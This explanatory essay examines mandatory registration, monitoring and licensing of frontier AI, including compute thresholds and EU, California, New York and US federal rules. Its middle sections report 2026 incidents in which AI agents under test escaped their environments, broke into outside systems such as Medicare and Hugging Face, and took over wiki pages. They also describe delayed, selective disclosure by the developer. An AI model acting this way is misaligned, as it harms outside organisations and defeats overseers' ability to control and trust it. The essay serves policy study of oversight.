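# Mandatory registration and government monitoring of advanced AI systems: what it would require and when it is justified

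## What registering, monitoring and controlling AI systems mean

Mandatory registration and government monitoring of advanced AI is a family of proposals for public oversight of the most capable AI systems. The companies that build these systems would have to enter them in an official record, let a public authority observe how they build and run them, and stop if that authority ordered it. Some supporters want little more than a list of who is building what, while others want governments to be able to refuse permission before anyone builds a system. Control here means a government's legal power to permit or stop AI development or use. A full regime combines registration, monitoring and control and applies all three to every AI system above some threshold. It is unclear whether any state would adopt a full regime before it came to see AI as a threat to survival, a shift that scholars of international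 relations call securitization.

### Frontier models and how developers make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, produce computer code and analyse images, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. Lawmakers define the frontier differently, some by the amount of computing used to develop a model and some by the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts a highly capable general-purpose model as a frontier model only if it could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a given model was able to do. The definition excludes narrow programs,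 however dangerous, such as one that only designs toxic molecules.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of an AI model into stages. A developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months, and software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers. The developer then builds the model into a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. In deployment, the developer makes the system available within the company or to the public. A developer can later withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot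 recall weights it has published for download.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, to pursue a goal with little human supervision.

### Training compute

A government that wants to single out frontier models needs a measure it can use early, ideally before the model exists. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for a training run. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second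 measures its speed. The two are easy to confuse because some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS.

Suppose a company trains a single model on 10,000 A100 chips for 100 days. At the chips' full rated speed, the run would use about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 per cent of that speed the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

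Heim and Koessler list several reasons for counting compute. Corvane can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler still want compute used only as a first filter, because some heavily trained models are harmless and some small models can do harm.

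Sources disagree on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about one per cent to the total, although they accept that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to enhance the model before deployment. The case for counting only pre-training has weakened since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and a pre-training total includes neither.

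### Five levels of intervention

**Registration** is a legal duty to enter a developer, model or agent in an official record before or soon after a defined event, such as public release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) includes a detailed sample form. Corvane would fill in its legal name, an emergency contact, the model's size, the training compute, the amount and type of training data, the results of any safety tests and the measures that protect the weights from theft. It would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The government learns that the model exists and who is responsible for it. The government may punish a missing or false entry, but registration gives it no control over the model itself. It also depends heavily on Corvane's honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom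 all rely on compute figures that developers supply, with no independent technical way to verify them.

**Reporting** is a duty to send the authority information, at set times or after an incident. A register entry describes Corvane's model on the day of filing, and reports cover what happens afterwards. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a current example, a bill in the US Congress. Under the bill, if Corvane found that its model had tried to resist shutdown, or that an intruder had stolen the weights, it would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce. The government still could not order Corvane to stop, and it would learn only of incidents that Corvane had noticed and chosen to report.

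**Monitoring** reduces that dependence. It means continuing observation of AI development or use by a government or by someone acting for it. Corvane would have to admit auditors or inspectors, or give them access to its records and its running model, and they might find things the company had missed or concealed. Monitoring alone doesn't give the government power to forbid anything, though it can supply evidence for a fine or an order. AI companies also use "monitoring" to mean watching their own products for misuse. McKernon and colleagues would at first ask developers only to describe that private monitoring, and would leave direct government observation until standards for it exist. Voluntary government testing doesn't count as monitoring here. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, examines models before release by agreement with developers, so Corvane could decline.

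Under **licensing**, an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two points at which a government could require a licence. With a deployment licence, Corvane could train its model freely but would have to show that it met set safety standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. With a development licence, Corvane would have to show before the training run began that it could keep the weights secure and had assessed the risks. The argument for a development licence is that thieves can steal a model before release, and a company can use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it. The government learns a great deal under either licence, because it refuses applicants who disclose too little.

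As an alternative to licensing, Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that enforces safety standards by penalising developers who break them. It could publish their names, fine them or, in serious cases, bar them from the market. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter methods look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing existing models might burden developers more than the risk justified.

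A **stop order** is a binding order to halt, slow, withdraw or shut down a system. Corvane may receive one even if it has done nothing wrong, and whether it holds a licence or doesn't need one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two American bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a working way to shut their systems down. A government needs both, because an order to shut down is useless if Corvane can't carry it out. If Corvane had published its weights, the order would not apply to copies held by others.

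These levels need not be introduced in sequence. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with a power of suspension. According to WLRN, its licences go to the independent bodies that assess AI companies rather than to models. An outright ban differs from licensing because it leaves the authority no individual cases to decide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes compute thresholds above which an activity is prohibited from lower ones above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

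### Developer, model and agent

A register can list companies, models or running agents, and what a government can learn from it depends on which of these it lists. New York's new register lists companies. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Officials can use such a list to see which companies to contact or sue. It is also easy to keep up to date, because companies are few and change slowly.

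Models are harder to count. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and has since grown to at least fifty. They propose giving each family one main entry and requiring a full new submission when a version exceeds its predecessors by a set margin, for example 20 per cent in size. Corvane could then patch its model every week without filing a form each time.

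Agents would be much harder to register because of their numbers. Corvane registers itself once and its model once, but its customers might start thousands of agents on that model in an afternoon, give each one different tools, and switch most of them off by evening. An entry for an agent would have to name whoever set it running, whom Corvane may not know. American lawmakers took up the issue after agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House announced that September, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for organisations on how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Under such guidelines, the organisations would keep the records themselves. A government register of agents would be a much larger undertaking.

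### A record, or a condition of lawful operation

Two registers that collect the same information can have different legal effects. In the weaker version, a developer that fails to file may be fined, but its model remains legal to sell and use. In the stronger version, registration is a condition of lawful operation. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes the stronger version. Developers would disclose details of their models confidentially to the government, and it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. McKernon and colleagues also want business customers to check that a model is registered, and to be fined if they don't. Customers would then help enforce the rule, because a phone maker that risks a fine will insist on seeing the developer's registration before it signs a contract.

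On paper, this is still some way from licensing. The registrar checks whether the form is complete and true, while a licensing authority decides whether the model is safe enough and can refuse it. McKernon and colleagues insist on this difference and would keep licences and mandatory standards out of the register altogether, but the gap is narrower than they suggest. Hadfield and colleagues name de-registration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, and where nobody may use an unregistered model, removing Corvane's model from the register takes it off the market. Officials' discretion over what counts as "inadequate" would then matter more than whether the statute calls the scheme registration or licensing. Both groups also think governments could later build licensing on top of a register, so critics who worry about that next step are not misreading them.

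### Where the proposal came from

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, is the early statement of the programme. Its two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and according to a note in the paper they do not necessarily agree with every claim. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. In response, they proposed a regulatory system with three parts. Experts, developers and public bodies would work out safety standards; registration and reporting would let regulators see what developers were doing; and a mechanism ranging from voluntary certification to licensing would secure compliance. They thought governments could immediately start work on standards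 and consider increasing regulators' visibility into AI development. They were more cautious about compulsion, because hasty rules might entrench poor standards or hamper safety research.

Hadfield and colleagues published their plan for a national register in the same month. In October 2023, a US executive order, no longer in force, told developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the start of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to register frontier models or obtain a licence for them, and the FRONTIER Act is still under revision in the House, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires any company whose general-purpose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and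 report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence first.

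## The argument that governments need a register

Supporters of a register argue roughly as follows:

1. Some AI systems can severely harm people who never agreed to take the risk.
2. A government cannot prevent that harm, or respond to it properly, unless it knows which systems exist and who runs them.
3. Developers who disclose only what they choose to disclose do not reliably give it that knowledge.
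4. A legal duty to register does, at an acceptable cost.

The list summarizes an argument that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has made since 2023, first with two co-authors and then alone. A reader can accept that AI is dangerous and that companies keep secrets but still doubt that registering AI systems with a government would help.

### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield's co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, at the time, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield and colleagues based their argument on officials' ignorance rather than on danger. In mid-2023 officials knew only what the makers of ChatGPT and its rivals had chosen to publish, and even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. The three objected that nobody in government could find out whether a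 chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and they did not claim to know themselves.

The 2023 proposal would have set the threshold by size and capability, slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A developer above the line would describe its model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. In the United States, the registry could begin as a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The proposal suggested that existing laws, such as those on exports, might allow the government to start without new legislation. Officials would keep the entries confidential to protect trade secrets, whereas the EU's draft AI Act called for a public database. The EU draft also placed further duties on developers, which the 2023 proposal deliberately left out.

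The authors argued that a register would let officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, because they would know whom to approach. The registry's staff would also build up expertise before they needed it in a crisis. And since most honest companies would comply, the police would have reason to look more closely at a developer that failed to register. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a register leaves out the companies that didn't comply, and officials would need some other way to find them.

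Part of the case for a register does not depend on the risk of catastrophe. Hadfield and colleagues thought it undemocratic for executives whose legal duties are to a company to decide alone how fast advanced AI spreads and which tests it must pass. They considered registration an ordinary requirement. Corporations, securities dealers, companies that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens already have to register.

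### Making an industry legible

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, places the idea in a longer history. She takes the word "legibility" from James Scott, who studied how states came to keep track of their subjects. Something is legible to a state when officials can identify it and link it to a person responsible for it. Early states mapped plots of land so that they could tax the owners, and the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its population from the fourth century BCE. American regulators now keep registers of pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, and every car has its own identification number. Hadfield calls registration legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and procedures a state needs before it can make or apply rules on any particular subject.

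Courts rely on company registration as much as regulators do. Someone who sues a company has to deliver the papers to a named person at an address, and the registration supplies both. Hadfield makes this point mainly about AI agents, whose registration raises problems of its own. She worries that regulators cannot see frontier models properly, for three reasons. The models have no single use, so no existing regulator of medicines or banks covers them. Their own makers cannot fully explain or predict what they do. And companies develop them under trade secrecy, at a cost that university researchers can't match. A safety agency can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but nobody outside a few companies can build a frontier model to see how it behaves.

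Hadfield would ask for slightly more than the 2023 proposal did. Developers would also state which safety tests they had run and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Like McKernon and colleagues, Hadfield would have business customers check that a model is registered, perhaps automatically each time their software calls it. The registry could then suspend a model's registration as a quick "off-switch". She leaves open whether a firm that downloads a model's weights for internal use should also have to check.

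Hadfield's most useful refinement is to put the threshold where the government's knowledge runs out, whether or not the risk begins there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning, but Bengio and Hinton believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun thinks the idea ridiculous. She argues that a government needs a register to settle such disputes on evidence. It need not decide who is right before creating one, so her case requires only that severe harm is a serious possibility.

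The evidence of severe harm was thin when the debate began. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) looked at a well-known exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots gave students without scientific training advice on causing a pandemic. They found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. But their comparison used the models of 2023, so it is poor evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

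### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

Hadfield made her case before the summer of 2026, when two companies found that AI agents they were testing had broken into the computers of other organisations, which had not agreed to take part in any test. The reported damage was limited, so the incidents are better evidence that AI companies impose risks on outsiders than that those risks are severe. They are most useful for checking what governments knew.

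The Australian case has the fullest record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs.

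OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident as low in impact, informed the country's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

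Ninety-two days passed between the break-in and that last date. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For at least 29 more, it knew but did not tell the Australians. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The news took the remaining nine days to pass through the Australian government.

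A register would have done little about most of this delay. Australian officials already knew about OpenAI. They needed to know about the break-in, which happened in June and so could not have been included in an entry filed in the spring. The model was also unreleased, so a scheme that registers models when developers deploy them would not have listed it in any country. A register could plausibly have helped in the final nine days, because it would have given OpenAI an obvious office to write to, with staff who understood what they were reading. A reporting deadline might have shortened the 29 days of silence, but only better detection inside OpenAI could have shortened the 54 days before them.

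In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face noticed first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted detection raised the alarm. When the company went public on 16 July, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI realised its models were the attackers only after it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials cancelled and learned that they already had been.

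The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which draws on OpenAI's August technical report, describes earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories.

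Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that governments must know who runs which systems. For several days Hugging Face could report a crime to the police but could not identify a suspect. Even so, a register of frontier developers would have given the police only a short list of companies to call. To trace the attack to one of those companies, investigators would have needed a way to link an agent to its operator.

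OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never put on the market, and The Next Web points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover such a model. A register that requires registration only at deployment has the same gap. If lawmakers had required registration at the start of training, officials would have known by May that the model existed, but not that it had escaped its test environment.

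Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, did not cover the attack either. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53, three of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

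In the third case, according to Engadget, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. This case is harder to judge because it is much less well documented than the Australian case on when Anthropic found each breach and when it told any authority. Under Hadfield's scheme, Anthropic would have told the registry what tests it had run on any model it meant to deploy, but it could not have reported a break-in that it had not yet noticed.

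### The case that voluntary disclosure worked

These events can also be read in the companies' favour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day searching for more. OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic announced its own breaches. A registry that only collected forms would probably not have produced as much information.

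But OpenAI started looking only after someone else's discovery had embarrassed it. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company found the Australian breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face revelations. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker defences, the review might have come much later or not at all.

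OpenAI was also selective about what it disclosed. Earlier in the year, its agents had taken over pages of a German wiki and used them as a message board. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew of this for weeks before it became public and kept quiet. When the company invited researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it set the terms. Fortune (2026) describes a review that covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI answered that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which is a fair excuse but also a good reason to set one.

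Counting successes is also an unreliable way to judge voluntary disclosure, because the public can count only the incidents that a company disclosed or a victim caught. The count omits the incidents that would show voluntary disclosure failing.

The claim that voluntary disclosure is unreliable therefore still holds up fairly well after the year's events. But it supports a duty to report incidents, and registration would at most help with that. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it then did.

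Compulsory reporting could also backfire, because a company that may be prosecuted over what it reports has a motive not to look for problems. This is a current concern in Australia, where a government taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. OpenAI's proposal for California would address part of the problem by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

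### Names on a list

Critics often complain that registers record names without reducing the danger. Guha and colleagues come close to this view in their study of American proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Cuéllar, who helped design the 2023 register, also co-wrote this study, which is one of the most careful criticisms of it. Guha and colleagues think a register is most clearly worthwhile when officials can use it to make decisions, and they want governments to show first that a lack of information is what holds back good regulation.

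By that standard, a bare register would have failed in 2026. No entry of the kind Hadfield describes would have given officials grounds to intervene in May or June. The useful information, that models under test had reached the internet, was in OpenAI's internal alerts.

Guha and colleagues nevertheless concede that a register would have several indirect benefits, two of which look more important now than in 2024. One is that it would help officials tell which incident reports concern the same model, without which the reports are of little use. More than 100 organisations around the world each hold their own notice from OpenAI, so matching reports to models is now a practical problem, and an official identifier for each model would help to solve it.

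Guha and colleagues suggest that developers could register their safety tests in advance, including the data and measures they intend to use, as researchers do with clinical trials. Their concern was cheating on benchmarks, but the break-ins of 2026 also happened during tests. With a register of planned tests, officials would at least have known when a company was about to run a model with its safeguards off, though they would still have had to recognise which tests were dangerous.

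A duty to register may also change how companies behave. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. Hadfield expects something similar from AI developers, who would have to know what they were building to describe it.

### Whether officials could run it

Guha and colleagues' other criticisms are practical. A legislature may want to register models that could cause a catastrophe, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that potential. A model's abilities can also grow after officials have assessed it, when someone fine-tunes it, prompts it differently or connects it to new tools. Size and training compute are easier to measure, but small models keep improving, so regulators who rely on size may have to keep lowering the threshold.

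Each reduction in the registration threshold brings in more models. Hugging Face hosted over 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, and even a small fraction of those could swamp an office that had to read every entry. Its staff would miss errors, and might miss the few entries that mattered.

Developers may also try to stay off the register. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to fail the test that would require registration while keeping its abilities. Staying below a threshold by building a safer system serves the law's purpose, so officials would have to distinguish that from evasion.

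The most worrying precedent for a register is the federal database in which American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55 per cent broke the reporting rules. Late reports could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

Hadfield has a reasonable answer on volume. A threshold at the frontier would cover few developers, so officials would notice if one of them failed to file. It would also spare most independent and open-source researchers. Much public knowledge of large models comes from their work, and Guha and colleagues fear that heavy paperwork would slow it down. Hadfield would also have customers do some of the enforcement, which the clinical trials database cannot do. But this would not work for a model that a company uses only internally,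 because there would be no customers to cut off if its registration were suspended.

Hadfield has less to offer on how to keep entries accurate. Penalties for fraud would deter some false entries, but a company can also leave out risks it hasn't recognized. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. In June it could have filled in the form in good faith and still given officials no hint of what was about to happen. To learn more than the company had understood, the government would need inspectors or direct access to the company's records. Hadfield's estimate that registration need not be a major burden does not include the cost of either.

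## Which systems would be covered

Supporters of a full regime usually want it to apply to every AI system above some level of capability. A legislature can't simply write that into a statute, because a developer has to know whether the law applies to it, ideally before it spends millions of dollars on a training run, when the model has no capabilities to measure yet.

### Risk, capability and compute

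Lawmakers who define coverage by capability have to choose which abilities count and what level of each triggers regulation, since a model may be good at finding flaws in software and poor at laboratory biology. Test scores also depend on the tools and prompts the tester chooses, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to look for those that produce its model's highest scores.

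Regulators care about capability because of the harm it makes possible, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limiting the risk itself. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and older industries have long used them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

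Nobody can yet estimate such a chance reliably, so Koessler and colleagues propose setting a capability threshold instead. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable and map the ways a model could contribute to the harm. It would then look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A model that reached this threshold would need extra safety measures before its developer could go ahead. Training compute would serve only as a first filter.

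The main advantage of setting a numerical risk limit in advance is that it stops a company from choosing the limit after it has seen the results and wants to release the model. But the limit also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. For that reason, and because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use the estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. They think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

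California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), partly follows this scheme. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. This sets a severity threshold but gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers then define their own capability thresholds. Capability therefore affects what Corvane must do under the law, but not whether the law applies to it.

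### Five criteria and their numbers

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the law's definitions. The Legislature told it to prefer criteria that are simple, that developers can apply before training or deployment, and that outsiders can verify. These standards are sensible, but a criterion can meet all of them and still have little to do with how dangerous a system is. The table compares the five main candidates.

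| Criterion | What it measures | Who can verify it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Performance on tests of chosen abilities | Anyone with a sound test and full access to the model | Results come late and vary with tools, instructions and effort |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | The developer in advance; a cloud company that rents out the chips | Misses efficient small models and computation during use |
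| Training cost | The market price of that computation | Officials, if they know the compute and the price | Cheaper chips take models below the line |
| Developer revenue or spending | The size of the company | Auditors and tax authorities | Misses small companies with dangerous models |
| Official designation | An official's judgement of a model | Outsiders only if the official publishes reasons | Developers can't predict it, and politics may influence it |

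The EU's AI Act combines three of these. Under Article 51 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if technical tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities. The EU can therefore cover a small model if someone notices that it is dangerous. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether a model is general-purpose and so subject to the Act's basic duties.

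California sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

New York's original law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's earlier text required developers to assess these costs themselves, using average cloud prices. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.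 It exempts universities in the state that do academic research. Revenue is easier to audit than a developer's estimate of its own computing costs, but it is less closely related to what makes a model dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the federal bill on shutting systems down, was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would apply only if the computing used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. California counts revenue from any source, so a car maker that trained one very large model for its own factories would be a large frontier developer there but would fall outside the federal bill. The bill would also exclude a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales,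 while California would give it only the lighter duties.

The closest thing to a capability threshold in American policy is a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires several agencies to develop it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary (Mondaq, 2026). The order asks developers for access to such models up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and it states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

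The advantage of a secret test is that developers can't tune a model to the questions. But Corvane could not tell in advance whether its model would qualify, and would find it hard to contest the result. That matters little while the scheme is voluntary, but if Congress turned it into a licensing law, a company could break the law by exceeding a threshold it was not allowed to know. The benchmark also covers only cyberattacks, so it would not identify a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

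### Three invented models

The European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines a method for estimating training compute from a model's design, as well as one based on hardware. For a typical language model, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes, often parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use just a fraction of their weights for any one token.

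Suppose Corvane trains three models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 line | Above the 10^26 line in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Medium | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Large | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

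The small model would still count as a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk. The medium model falls under the EU's stricter rules but under neither state's frontier law. Only the large model meets every compute test, and it exceeds the American threshold by just 8 per cent. If Corvane trained it on 41 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, the total would fall below that threshold, to 9.84 × 10^25, probably with little loss of ability. If Corvane later added 2 per cent more computation in reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold again. Whether a model this close is covered depends on how carefully the company keeps records of its post-training.

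Applying the Kill Switch Act's $100 million test requires putting a price on compute. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the large model costs $150 million to train, the medium one $25 million and the small one about $8 million, so only the large model meets the threshold. If the rental price halves, the same large model costs $75 million and no longer meets it.

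The date used to price the computing therefore matters. New York's original law and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, both used prices at the start of training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) refers only to "the prevailing market price", as determined by the homeland security secretary, so a model could arguably leave the bill's scope as computing prices fall. The bill also counts computing used to develop a system, which could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final training run.

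### How a fixed line ages

Even if the price of computing never changed, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is roughly a 2.8-fold fall each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an annual fall of between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Since its data stop in 2023, before most of the recent gains from post-training, a sixfold fall isn't implausible.

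If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 / log r years to fall tenfold. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years if r is 3, or about 1.3 years if r is 6.

At these rates, the existing lines look outdated. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, Corvane's small model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, could match a model that would have needed about 1.8 × 10^26 in 2023. That would have put it above the order's line, but it is now below every compute line for frontier models. This calculation is rough, because the efficiency estimates are based on general performance at predicting text, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate. But the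 problem would remain unless the real rate were much slower.

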